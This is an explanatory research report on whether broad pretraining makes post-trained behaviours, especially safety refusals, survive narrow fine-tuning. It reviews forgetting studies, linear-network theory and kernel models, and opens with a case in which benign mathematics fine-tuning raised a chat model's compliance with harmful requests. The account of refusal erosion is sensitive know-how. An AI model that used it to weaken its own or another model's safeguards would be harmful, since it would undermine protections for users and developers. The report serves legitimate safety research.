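# Does broad pretraining protect learned behaviors from narrow fine-tuning?

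## The question and the terms it needs

Developers train a large language model first on a very large body of general text, in a long stage called pretraining, and then in shorter stages to follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. Anyone who obtains the finished model can train it further on a small dataset for a particular job, which is called narrow fine-tuning. This can damage behaviors unrelated to that job. Researchers have proposed protections at every stage. One is to broaden the pretraining data, which might make the behaviors that developers add later last longer.

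Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give a clear case of the damage in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. OLMo-2-13B-Instruct, an open chat model from the Allen Institute for AI, initially complied with 1% of 288 harmful requests. After training on 1,600 examples from GSM8K, a public collection of school mathematics problems unrelated to safety, it complied with 24% to 36% of the same requests, depending on the random seed.

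Different pretraining might have prevented this, since the same mathematics training left seven other chat models in the experiment within three percentage points of where they had started. But those models also differ from OLMo 2 in size and in how their developers taught them to refuse. The contrast may not be stable either. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept refusing after training on GSM8K in the tests by Cao and colleagues, whereas *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes substantial safety losses in the same model after training on the same collection. Both studies used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so the different results probably come from finer settings or the safety tests.

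### Stages, features and erosion

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs the network on an example, measures how wrong its output is (the *loss*) and shifts every trainable weight slightly to reduce the loss. *Pretraining*, the long first stage, uses a large, general body of data. For a language model, the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and the data contain billions or trillions of tokens. *Post-training* covers the developer's later stages, which teach instruction following, safety behavior or a special skill. *Narrow fine-tuning* is further training on a small set of data from one domain or task. *Benign fine-tuning* is fine-tuning on harmless data by someone who doesn't intend to weaken the model's safety behavior. The GSM8K case is both narrow and benign.

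The network computes many intermediate quantities between input and output, which this report calls *features*. One feature might have a high value when a text is in French, and another when a request concerns weapons. Many behaviors can depend on the same feature, and changing one weight can affect many features. Fine-tuning on mathematics shifts whatever weights reduce the loss on mathematics, regardless of what else those weights do. Harmful requests are *out-of-distribution* here, meaning they come from a different source or situation than the fine-tuning data, so changes in how the model handles them don't affect the training loss.

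*Erosion*, or forgetting, is the loss of an earlier behavior through later training, and *retention* is how well the behavior works afterwards. Both terms describe what the model does and leave open whether the underlying information is gone. Early researchers found that some networks that failed every test on old material could relearn it very quickly, so part of the old learning must have survived.

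Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989 and called it *catastrophic interference*. They trained a network on the sums involving one until it had mastered them, then trained it on the sums involving two. Its score on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of the new training, according to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999). The idea that earlier training might protect a network is nearly as old. *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, French's summary of a 1993 workshop, credits the psychologist Phil Hetherington with training a network beforehand on a large body of items of the same type as the new ones. Hetherington reported that this could virtually eliminate interference. His extra data were both plentiful and closely matched to the later task, and that description alone doesn't show which of these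 properties protected the network.

The most common remedy today is *replay*, which mixes earlier training data into later training. It needs the cooperation of whoever does the fine-tuning. Much of the appeal of a remedy in pretraining is that developers could use it even when they release a model and then have no say in what people do with it.

### Three things that "coverage" can mean

People who say that a model had wide pretraining coverage may have any of three properties in mind.

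*Breadth* is how many different domains, tasks or situations the pretraining data contain. Suppose one model is pretrained on 100 billion tokens of encyclopedia articles, and another on 100 billion tokens split equally among encyclopedia articles, novels, program code and court rulings. Neither set contains a refusal, so the models differ only in breadth. For an agent that plays a game, the situations are positions in the game. The *state coverage gap* is a separate problem that arises when the agent, during later training, visits only some of the positions it could already handle.

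*Amount* is the number of examples or tokens, regardless of their variety. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) vary amount almost in isolation. They train two small networks, each with six million weights, on the same kind of text, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000. The second network gets about 850 times as much data, with hardly any added variety.

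*Specific exposure* is whether the pretraining data included the behavior that should last. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) provide this exposure deliberately. They take the most harmful passages in a web collection, use a language model to turn them into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something dangerous and the other declines and explains why, and add the dialogues to the pretraining data. The model is therefore trained on refusals long before post-training begins.

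Breadth, amount and specific exposure are hard to separate in practice. With a fixed token budget, adding a domain leaves fewer tokens for the others. Without a fixed budget, adding a domain increases both breadth and the total amount of data. A broad enough web crawl will also include conversations in which someone refuses a request, so an apparent benefit of breadth may come from unplanned specific exposure.

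The difficulty is much worse with released models, because developers improve many things at once when they build a new one. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the pretraining data changed between two generations of Alibaba's models. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as Qwen2.5, and the number of languages rose from 29 to 119. The developers also used their earlier models to write trillions of tokens of new text, including textbooks, question-and-answer pairs and instructions. If Qwen3 kept its behaviors better than Qwen2.5, the amount of data, its breadth or specific exposure could each explain the difference, as could changes in architecture or post-training.

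Choosing models from different companies does not help. According to *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, with an emphasis on eight languages, and Gemma-3-12B on about 12 trillion in more than 140. Llama therefore ranks first by amount and Gemma by number of languages, which is only a rough measure of variety. Outsiders usually cannot establish specific exposure, because few developers publish their data. The ones who do show that there is no sharp boundary between general and specialized training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) explains that OLMo 2, the model in the opening case, received a special mix of data late in its pretraining. For its successor, *Olmo 3* (2025) lists a late mix of 100 billion tokens, 5% of them instruction data, so a "pretrained" model of this sort has already been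 trained on some of the kind of data used in post-training.

### The drop and the level that remains

Suppose narrow fine-tuning lowers model A's accuracy on a set of questions from 80% to 60%, and model B's from 60% to 55%. B looks far better protected because it lost 5 points and A lost 20, but A still scores 5 points higher than B after fine-tuning.

The *drop* is the score on the old task before the update minus the score after it. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) defines forgetting as this drop, separate from how much performance remains and from the score on the new task. The *level* is the score on the old task after the update. Choosing which model to release requires knowing the level, while understanding what fine-tuning did requires knowing the drop. However, a drop can be small simply because the model barely had the behavior before the update.

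Cao and colleagues report a real example. They measure the *harmful-response rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with (many papers call it the attack success rate), so lower is better. Ministral-8B-Instruct had a rate of 24% before it was trained on mathematics and between 22% and 25% afterward. Judged by the change, its refusals were very durable. But its final rate was roughly the same as in two of the three OLMo 2 runs, even though OLMo 2 had started at 1%.

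When two models start from the same score, the drop and the final level rank them the same way, because the model that loses less also ends higher. Careful experiments therefore try to equalize the starting scores. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) keep post-training their models until the loss on unseen examples of the target data stops improving. In their main controlled test, this brings models with different pretraining to nearly the same starting point. Nobody has that control over released models, so studies of them need to report both the drop and the final level.

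### The learning–forgetting frontier

Even when two models start with the same score on an old behavior, the one that ends with the higher score may have kept more because it learned less from fine-tuning. The *learning rate* sets how far each training step moves the weights. At a learning rate of zero, the weights don't move, so the model keeps all its old behavior but learns nothing new. A milder tradeoff appears in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), where several of the tested techniques preserve old abilities better than ordinary fine-tuning in some settings but reach much lower accuracy on the new task.

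The amount a model forgets for a given gain on a new task also varies a great deal with the training settings. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned one model, Qwen2.5-7B, to call software tools, and compared two combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples used in each training step). The results differed by about one percentage point on the new task, but by more than nine points on a broad set of older abilities. If the two runs had used models with different pretraining, an observer could easily have attributed the gap in older abilities to the pretraining.

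For that reason a single run per model says little. The better procedure is to fine-tune each model many times under different settings and record two numbers for each run: success on the new task, *N*, and retention of the old behavior, *R*. Some runs are pointless, because another run of the same model does at least as well on both counts and better on one. The runs that survive this test form the *learning–forgetting frontier*, the best retention attainable at each level of success on the new task. In symbols, the frontier at success level *n* is

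*R\**(*n*) = the largest *R*(*s*) over all settings *s* for which *N*(*s*) ≥ *n*.

One model is better protected than another at level *n* if its *R\**(*n*) is higher. Suppose that, after fine-tuning, hypothetical model C scores 50% on the new task and retains 75% on the old one, while hypothetical model D scores 80% and retains 70%. These results don't show which is more durable, because the models reached different levels on the new task. To compare them at the same level, someone would have to train C to 80% on the new task and measure what it retains. It might retain 72% or 40%, or it might never reach 80%. The two frontiers may also cross, so that C is the safer choice for light fine-tuning and D for heavy. In that case, neither model is more robust at every level.

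Studies apply the principle in different ways. Feng and colleagues sweep the learning rate and plot the whole frontier, using loss on unseen text because accuracy is noisy in models as small as theirs. Marek and colleagues train until the model reaches a fixed loss on the new data, then compare how much of the old learning remains. They count a run as failed if it has not reached that loss after 100 passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues also consider the reverse comparison, which sets a tolerable level of forgetting and compares how much new learning is possible within that limit.

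A model with broad pretraining may already be fairly good at the new task, and so need only a small update to reach the same level of success as other models. The smaller update will tend to cause less forgetting. This benefits users, but it doesn't show that broad pretraining makes a behavior resist a given amount of change. Separating the two effects requires a further comparison, at equal improvement on the new task or equal movement of the weights.

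### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can derive exactly why pretraining data should matter in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Feng and colleagues, for example, analyze a two-layer linear network that learns three regression tasks in turn. Such proofs identify a possible mechanism and the conditions it needs, but they don't establish whether a large language model meets those conditions.

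Only controlled pretraining experiments, which train several models from scratch and change one property of the data, can separate breadth, amount and specific exposure with any confidence. Each comparison needs at least two complete pretraining runs, so the models are usually small. Changing only one property can also be difficult. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) keep the architecture and data sources fixed and vary whether safety-related data enter a 600-billion-token run from the start, after 20% or after 60%. Each model later gets one pass through GSM8K. But a later start also means fewer safety-related tokens in total, so timing and the amount of specific exposure vary together. Feng and colleagues address this problem in one of their experiments by holding the number of specialized tokens constant and changing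 only how many appear in pretraining.

Released models are realistic in size and have the post-training that users encounter. Comparing them can show that durability differs and by how much, and can refute the claim that more data always protects learned behaviors. For the reasons above, these comparisons can rarely show which property of the data caused the difference.

Safety studies measure refusals directly, while most other work measures accuracy or loss on some skill. The safety study closest to the opening case is by Maini and colleagues. They vary the safety content of the pretraining data, give the models nearly identical post-training, and then fine-tune on GSM8K to see whether the refusals hold. Because their treatment puts the desired behavior into the pretraining data, even a large effect would not show what broader pretraining data alone would do.

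## How a narrow update changes a model's features

The effect of sharing weights between behaviors is easiest to follow in a network small enough to solve on paper. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a two-layer linear network to explain why an image model often handles unfamiliar pictures worse after full fine-tuning than after a lighter update that leaves its features unchanged.

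### Feature distortion in a two-layer model

The first layer, *B*, turns an input *x*, a list of *d* numbers, into a much shorter list of *k* features, *Bx*. The second layer, the *output layer* *v*, computes the prediction, *v* · *Bx*, which is a weighted sum of the features. Pretraining supplies *B*. The output layer is new, because the new task has its own labels, and it starts from random weights or zero. Full fine-tuning then adjusts both layers to reduce the squared error on the new task.

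Suppose that the network sees one training example and its prediction exceeds the target by *e*. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the two layers by

Δ*B* = −2η*e* *v* *x*ᵀ  and  Δ*v* = −2η*e* *Bx*.

The features of another input *u* change by Δ*Bu* = −2η*e* *v* (*x* · *u*). If *u* is perpendicular to *x*, then *x* · *u* is zero and the features of *u* do not change. The same is true at every step and for every training example, so fine-tuning changes an input's features only through the part of the input that lies in the span of the training inputs. But the output layer *v* multiplies the features of every input, so changing *v* can alter the prediction for *u* even though the training data contain nothing like *u*.

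Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change in features *feature distortion*. After fine-tuning, the output layer fits the altered features of the training inputs, but the model also applies it to the unchanged features of all other inputs.

### A worked example

In a simple example, a network with a single feature takes two numbers and predicts *v*(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂), and the correct answer is always *x*₁ + *x*₂. Pretraining has produced the correct feature weights, *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 1. Only the new output layer is wrong, with *v* = 0.5. The fine-tuning data consist of the input (1, 0) with target 1. Ideally, fine-tuning would raise *v* to 1 and leave *b*₁ and *b*₂ unchanged.

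Gradient descent raises *b*₁ as well. The loss is (*vb*₁ − 1)², so *v* moves at a rate proportional to *b*₁, and *b*₁ at a rate proportional to *v*, with the same constant. If the steps are tiny, which mathematicians idealize as *gradient flow*, it follows that *v*² − *b*₁² never changes. At the start it equals 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. Training ends when *vb*₁ = 1, and putting *b*₁ = 1/*v* into the conserved quantity gives

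*v*⁴ + 0.75*v*² − 1 = 0,

so *v* ends near 0.83 and *b*₁ near 1.20.

The network now gets the training input right, since 0.83 × 1.20 is 1. But *b*₂ is still 1, so the network predicts 0.83 at (0, 1), where the correct value is 1. Training *v* alone would have brought *v* to 1 and made every prediction correct.

Stopping training at another point would not help. The prediction at (0, 1) is right only when *v* = 1, and by then the conserved quantity would make both *b*₁ and the prediction on the training input about 1.32. The general proof also rests on these two cases. Either the output layer stays far from its correct value and predictions in the untrained directions are wrong, or it gets close and the features in the trained directions change too much.

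### What the theorem assumes

The main theorem gives a lower limit on the out-of-distribution error of full fine-tuning. It needs several conditions:

- The network is linear, the loss is squared error, and training follows gradient flow.
- The training inputs span *m* directions, with *m* smaller than *d* − *k*, so many directions go untrained.
- The test inputs vary in directions that the training inputs lack.
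- The pretrained features have some component in the untrained directions. If they lay wholly within the trained ones, fine-tuning could only rescale them.
- The pretrained features lie within a distance ε of ideal ones, which would suit the training and test inputs alike.

Under these conditions, at every moment of training,

√(error) ≥ √σ × [ (cos θ / √*k*) × min(φ, φ²/‖*w*‖) / (1 + ‖*w*‖)² − ε ].

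Here *w* is the correct map from inputs to outputs, σ is the smallest variation of the test inputs in any direction, cos θ measures how far the pretrained features extend into the untrained directions, and φ measures how wrong the output layer is initially. With perfect features, ε is zero, but the right-hand side is still positive whenever φ is, so the predictions are imperfect no matter when training stops. Training only the output layer would give zero error in that case.

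The limit falls as ε grows. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to their method of proof, which has to allow for feature errors and fine-tuning errors cancelling out, rather than to worse features making fine-tuning safer. Once ε is large enough, the limit is negative and therefore uninformative. The theorem guarantees errors in some untrained directions, and they conjecture that errors occur in all of them.

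When the pretrained features are imperfect, full fine-tuning can also correct them along the trained directions. A second result shows that it then fits the new task better than training the output layer alone.

### Training the output layer first

In the theorem, the damage depends on φ, so one remedy is to train the output layer first, with the features frozen, and then train the whole model. The second stage starts with a good output layer, so it changes the features little. In the worked example, the first stage brings *v* to 1 and the loss to zero, so the second stage changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues prove that this works when the pretrained features are perfect, but they could not prove a comparable guarantee for imperfect ones.

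They then tested the method with deep networks on ten pairs of image datasets, where the test images differ from the training images in style, place or subtype.

| Method | Accuracy in distribution | Accuracy out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Train everything | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train the output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Output layer first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Early stopping based on the out-of-distribution test data raised full fine-tuning's accuracy on that data only to 61.3%, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the gap.

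The team also measured how far features moved on one animal dataset. After full fine-tuning, the average distance was 0.0188 for pictures like the training data and 0.0167 for other pictures. The theory correctly predicts which features move more, but in the linear model, features for inputs in untrained directions don't move at all. Here, features for the other pictures moved almost 90% as far as those for pictures like the training data. In a deep network, different inputs also share weights inside the feature layers. Training the output layer first reduced both distances to about 0.001. This result supports the remedy more strongly than the small difference between the two distances supports the proposed mechanism.

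Training the output layer before fine-tuning the whole network can fail when the new task needs a feature that pretraining did not supply. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study a nonlinear network that already has *m* correct features and must learn one more. Training the output layer alone gives the old features extra weight to make up for the missing one, so full fine-tuning from that point doesn't reach zero test error. Boursier and Flammarion instead train both layers together, with the output layer learning much faster. In the limit they analyze, the old features stay fixed while the network finds the new one, and the number of examples needed does not grow with *m*.

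If *v* learns ten times as fast as *b*₁ in the worked example, the conserved quantity becomes *v*²/10 − *b*₁², and the prediction at (0, 1) ends at 0.97 instead of 0.83. It is unclear how this carries over to real networks. Boursier and Flammarion assume random Gaussian inputs and features at right angles to each other. Kumar and colleagues found that, on their animal dataset, training the output layer first worked better than making it learn faster.

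All of this concerns how well a model learns a *new* task, whereas erosion is the loss of an *old* behavior. In the worked example, full fine-tuning improves the prediction at (0, 1) from 0.5 to 0.83, though it could have reached 1. A chat model also normally keeps its trained output layer when someone fine-tunes it, so there may be no badly initialized layer to cause erosion.

A small change to the example shows erosion. Suppose the network starts with *v* = *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 1, so it already answers correctly everywhere, and is then trained to answer 2 at (1, 0). The answer at (0, 1) should remain 1.

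| Start and new target | Weights trained | Final *v* | Final *b*₁ | Prediction at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New output layer (*v* = 0.5), target 1 | All | 0.83 | 1.20 | 0.83 |
| New output layer (*v* = 0.5), target 1 | Output layer only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Established output layer (*v* = 1), target 2 | All | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Established output layer (*v* = 1), target 2 | Output layer only | 2 | 1 | 2 |
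| Established output layer (*v* = 1), target 2 | Features only | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Training only the output layer was the best choice in the first case, where the new task agreed with what the features already encode and the shared layer applied the correction to every input. It is the worst choice in the second case because the new task conflicts with an old behavior, and changing a shared layer spreads that conflict across inputs. The image results therefore don't give a reason to expect that freezing a language model's features would protect its refusals.

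### Suppressed output and lost representations

In the erosion example, the answer at (0, 1) changes even though the feature weight *b*₂ never does. A model can thus lose a behavior while keeping the features behind it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, by Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), examines whether this happens in a language model, and for how long.

Luo and colleagues use an artificial grammar in their main experiments, so they know exactly what the network should have learned. Each sequence starts as one symbol. A rule replaces it with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with a pair, and after four rounds there are 16 tokens. In the basic version, each level has 24 symbols, and every symbol has six interchangeable expansions, which work like synonyms. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to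 predict the next token in these sequences. Then they deleted half of each symbol's expansions and continued training on sequences that used only the rest. This further training introduced no new expansions and did not explicitly penalize the deleted ones.

The experiment measured the network's output and internal state separately. One test counted how often the network used a deleted rule in the sequences it wrote. The other replaced one permitted expansion in a sequence with a deleted synonym, then compared the network's final-layer *representations*, the sets of features it computes for each input, before and after the swap. If the representations barely differ, the network still treats the two expansions as meaning the same thing.

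The network's use of deleted rules fell quickly from about one half to nearly zero, starting with the rules closest to the tokens. Its representations hardly changed during that time, and it could still process a passage containing deleted rules and continue it correctly with permitted ones. The representations of deleted and permitted synonyms diverged only after orders of magnitude more training, and as they did, the network lost its ability to interpret deleted rules.

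Luo and colleagues argue that the two changes have different causes, which they can check using the learning rate. They used Adam, a standard training method that makes each step roughly as long as the learning rate η, regardless of the gradient's size. After *t* steps, a weight has moved about η*t* if the steps all push it the same way, but only about η√*t* if they point randomly back and forth. The number of steps needed to move a fixed distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for a steady push and to 1/η² for a random walk.

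Across three learning rates, output was suppressed at a rate proportional to the learning rate, while representations drifted at a rate proportional to its square. Cutting the learning rate tenfold should therefore delay suppression tenfold and the loss of representations a hundredfold. Slower training should also leave the representations better preserved by the time the output has changed by a given amount.

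Two further tests support the explanation. In the first, the team changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. Use of the deleted rules then settled at a small constant value, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression did not cause the decay. In the second, a steady pull toward the pretrained weights delayed the decay, or prevented it when strong enough, but did not change the early suppression. Keeping weights near their starting point may therefore not protect a behavior, since a small movement is enough to suppress it.

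When the team retrained networks on the full grammar, those still in the intermediate period recovered the rules of the upper three levels faster than a fresh network learned them. After the longest fine-tuning, only the topmost rules kept that advantage. Recovery had already begun to slow while the representations were still intact, so part of the slowdown came from having to undo the suppression. This test used a single random seed.

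To see whether natural language behaves similarly, Luo and colleagues trained a network with about 34 million weights on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, and then on English alone. The network stopped writing French well before 100 steps of English-only training. They also compared its features for French sentences with its features for the same sentences with the words shuffled. The two became much more alike after about 100 steps, which suggests that the network was losing its ability to represent French sentences. When retrained on both languages from the 100-step point, the network recovered its French almost at once, but from 1,000 steps onward, recovery took nearly as long as it took a network that had never seen French to learn it. They found a similar sequence with English and Turkish, which have less structure in common.

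The intermediate period was short in this experiment. A hundred steps is about 3.3 million tokens, or a thousandth of the pretraining run, whereas the grammar networks kept their representations for much longer. In larger released code models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, the team trained away particular formatting styles and found the separation only in some cases. The main experiments also narrow the pretraining data without adding anything new. Mathematics training does not forbid refusals the way the restricted grammar forbids a rule, so the speed of suppression may not transfer. The distinction itself will probably transfer. It fits the OLMo 2 case, where Cao and colleagues could still read the harmfulness of requests from features in models that had become worse at refusing.

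### Output embeddings of absent tokens

A language model's output layer has a separate list of weights for each token in the vocabulary, called the token's *output embedding*. The model multiplies this embedding by the final features *h* to score the token, and a function called softmax turns all the scores into probabilities. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traces a large share of forgetting to the output embeddings of tokens that are rare or absent in the new data.

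Fine-tuning can change a token's output embedding even if the token never appears in the training text. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to a token and *h* is the model's final hidden state, the gradient for the token's output embedding is (*p* − 1)*h* when the token is the correct next one and *ph* when it isn't. When an English model is trained on Korean text, an English token that never appears there receives only the second kind of gradient, which lowers its score. These gradients are tiny because *p* is tiny, but they keep pointing in similar directions. Adam makes its steps nearly independent of the gradient's size, so small, consistent gradients move the embedding almost as far as large ones. Input embeddings, the weights that represent tokens as the model reads them, aren't affected in this way because they change only when their token occurs in the text.

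Han and colleagues tested the explanation by freezing one group of weights at a time during training on 40 million tokens of Korean. In five models with up to 1.4 billion weights, freezing the output embeddings with the smallest gradients prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting without reducing how much Korean the models learned. Freezing an equal number of weights between the input and output embeddings prevented 0.4% to 12%. Freezing weights gives better evidence than measuring which weights moved most, because weights can move far without doing harm.

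The amount of forgetting also depended on the vocabulary of the new data. For each new dataset, Han and colleagues calculated the share of the old test text made up of tokens that occur fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For Pythia-410M, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, this share was 34% with mathematics, 56% with code and 63% with Korean. Loss on the old text rose by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 respectively. The ranking was the same for two other models, but the share predicted the amount of forgetting poorly across models.

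Raising one constant in Adam prevents much of the damage. Adam divides each weight's average recent gradient by the gradient's recent size plus this constant, which is normally 10⁻⁸. Raising it to 10⁻⁴ for the output layer alone shrinks the steps that come from very small gradients. This removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven models with up to 12 billion weights. An eighth, smaller model collapsed at its usual learning rate and showed a similar benefit only at lower rates. Editing the embeddings after training reversed less than 5% of the forgetting.

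This mechanism probably doesn't explain the loss of refusals after training on GSM8K. Han and colleagues tested Alpaca, a collection of instructions that is in English, like GSM8K, and whose vocabulary resembled the old data. Freezing the output embeddings removed less than 3% of the forgetting in the two models with separate input and output embeddings. Freezing the feed-forward layers in the body removed 28% and 40%, but also reduced learning of the new task. LoRA, the method in the opening case, also normally leaves the output layer unchanged. When Han and colleagues let that layer train alongside LoRA, forgetting became 23 times as large.

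This result matters more for updates that switch language or domain. It is also a reason not to treat forgetting as one process, since a freeze that helps after fine-tuning on Korean does almost nothing after fine-tuning on English instructions.

### When first-order models predict forgetting

Whether the damage passes through the output layer or the body, a single small step affects two inputs in a way that a formula can capture. Let *g*(*x*) be the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise the prediction for *x* fastest. A training step on *x* changes the prediction for *u* in proportion to *g*(*u*) · *g*(*x*), the overlap between the two directions. With no overlap, the step leaves *u* alone. The function that returns these overlaps is the *neural tangent kernel*. For the two-layer model it is

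*K*(*u*, *x*) = (*Bu*) · (*Bx*) + ‖*v*‖² (*u* · *x*).

The first term is the effect of changing the output layer, and the second is the effect of changing the features. In the worked example, with *x* = (1, 0) and *u* = (0, 1), the first term is 1 and the second is 0. All the influence on the untrained input therefore comes through *v* at the start.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, apply the same split to language models, token by token. They distinguish two ways in which training can make an old prediction worse. A few training tokens may conflict strongly with it, typically where the model was confident of one token and the data contain another. Or many weak conflicts may add up. Filtering out the most extreme updates helps with the first problem, but giving the new training answers a distinct response format worked better for the second.

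Overlap also helps explain which facts a model forgets when it learns others. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats a model as a memory that stores each fact under a key derived from its subject. When the new facts were about random identifiers, whose keys overlap little with those of real entities, forgetting stayed between 0 and 4 percentage points even after a million new facts. It rose sharply when the new facts used meaningful names. This account predicts more forgetting when keys overlap more and less when the model was confident of the old fact, but it predicts only the order of the results, not their size.

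Going from one step to a whole training run requires a further assumption, namely that the overlaps stay the same as the weights move. If they do, there is a formula for the final change in the old predictions. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, build on earlier kernel work to obtain it. With one old input *u* and one training example *x*, and no penalty on moving the weights, it reduces to

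change at *u* = *K*(*u*, *x*) / *K*(*x*, *x*) × (target − initial prediction at *x*).

In the worked example *K*(*x*, *x*) is 1.25, so the formula gives a change of 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 at (0, 1) and a final value of 0.90. The true value is 0.83, because *b*₁ and *v* grow during training and alter the overlaps. If only *v* trains, the formula gives exactly 1, which is correct. Hidekel and Raviv's general formula is likewise exact with frozen features and squared error, but only a local approximation for full fine-tuning. With frozen features, its predictions matched the measured changes in large image models almost perfectly. On two small image benchmarks, one to six directions in the space of old predictions accounted for 50% to 90% of the forgetting.

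According to *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), which extends the approach to generated text, exact results of this kind are still mostly limited to linear models with squared error. The paper also gives a reason for fast relearning. Fine-tuning can leave parts of the earlier solution in place when they don't affect the current training objective.

Luo and colleagues tested the assumption by training each real transformer alongside a linearized version whose overlaps could not change. Both began to drop deleted rules at the same time at the lowest level of the grammar, but the linearized version was slower at every higher level. Real networks therefore adjust their features even during the fast phase, when the measured representations of synonyms seem stable.

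Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, studied forgetting in models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They selected 64 facts per run and tracked each fact's *margin*, which is how much higher the model scored the right answer than the highest-scoring wrong one. They counted a fact as forgotten once its margin fell below zero. Their first-order model predicted the effects of small, deliberate changes to the weights well, with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998 at the standard learning rate. But all five forecasts of forgetting that they based on it and registered in advance failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact required a change in the weights about 18 times larger than any they had used to check the predictions.

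A more modest use did work. Before a run, Su and Zhang estimate how far a fact's margin is from the danger line, *a*, and how much the fact's sensitivity to the weights will change over the run, expressed as a shift in margin, *R*. If *R* is smaller than *a*, they can calculate an upper limit on the probability of forgetting. The limit held in all 112 conditions they tried. They used it to certify 24% of the eligible facts as having less than a 5% chance of being forgotten, and the models forgot none of those in more than 34,000 checks. A version without *R* certified 81% but failed in 14 conditions, always on facts whose *R* was at least as large as *a*.

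These runs lasted only 40 or 80 steps and used plain gradient descent with LoRA. Under Adam, which most developers use, the response to a nudge stopped being proportional to its size after about ten steps. First-order models therefore seem reliable for small updates and for facts with a large margin, but not for the larger changes that cause most forgetting.

### Pretraining as a fixed starting point

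None of these studies deliberately varied pretraining coverage. Kumar and colleagues come closest to discussing it, remarking that features could be near ideal if the pretraining data were large and included inputs like those in both the later training set and the test set. This assumption combines breadth with amount, and their theorem shows that fine-tuning can distort even features this good. When they substituted a weaker pretrained model, full fine-tuning scored 71% on unfamiliar pictures, compared with 66% for training only the output layer. A better pretrained model may thus have more useful features for fine-tuning to damage. But the two pretrained models differed in training method and quality, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of their data.

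The grammar experiments by Luo and colleagues include an unplanned comparison between networks trained on grammars with six expansions per symbol and networks trained on grammars with eight or ten. The latter saw more varied sequences and kept their representations for longer. But they also had ten times as many pretraining steps and ended up with larger weights, and Luo and colleagues caution that the comparison can't separate the effects of variety, training length and weight size.

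The kernel formulas start from the pretrained weights, so they allow for an effect of pretraining coverage. Different pretraining data could reduce the overlap between a refusal and a mathematics problem, widen the margin by which the model prefers to refuse, or shrink the update that mathematics requires. The analysis has to include pretraining to determine which of these happens, if any.

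## What theory predicts about pretraining coverage

Feng and colleagues add pretraining to the analysis by training the previous section's two-layer linear network on a pretraining task, then a post-training task, then a fine-tuning task. They borrow this setup from work on why very long pretraining can make language models harder to fine-tune.

### Features that only early exposure creates

In each task, the network has to reproduce a linear map from inputs to outputs. Feng and colleagues assume that the three maps act along the same directions and differ only in how much they stretch the input along each one. A feature in this model is one such direction, and its *strength* is the amount of stretching (mathematically, a singular value). There are three types:

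- *Invariant* features have the same strength in all three tasks. They stand for general language ability.
- *Inconsistent* features are active in all three tasks, but post-training requires a higher strength than pretraining or fine-tuning does.
- *Specialized* features are active only in post-training. The inputs in pretraining and fine-tuning don't vary along these directions at all.

A skill from post-training can rest on inconsistent features or on specialized ones, and this decides whether it lasts.

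Let *s* be the strength the network has learned so far for a specialized feature, β the strength that post-training requires, and α the fraction of the pretraining mix that comes from the post-training data. If both layers start with the same tiny weight for the feature, gradient flow gives

d*s*/d*t* = 4α*s*(β − *s*).

Without any exposure, α is zero and *s* never changes, however long pretraining lasts. With some exposure, *s* at first grows exponentially at a rate proportional to αβ, so mixing raises the feature's effective strength in the pretraining data from 0 to αβ. Linear networks that start from tiny weights learn features in order of effective strength, and the theorem assumes pretraining stops once the network has learned as many features as there are invariant and inconsistent ones. The network therefore learns a specialized feature during pretraining only if αβ exceeds the effective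 strength of the inconsistent features.

In an invented case, one inconsistent feature has strength 0.2 in pretraining and fine-tuning and 5.2 in post-training, and one specialized feature has β = 20. If post-training data make up 2% of the pretraining mix, the threshold is 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 5.2 = 0.3. The specialized feature reaches 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, so the network learns it. At 1%, the threshold would be 0.25 and the feature would reach only 0.2, so the network would miss it. A specialized feature that is stronger in post-training can be learned with a smaller share of post-training data in the mix.

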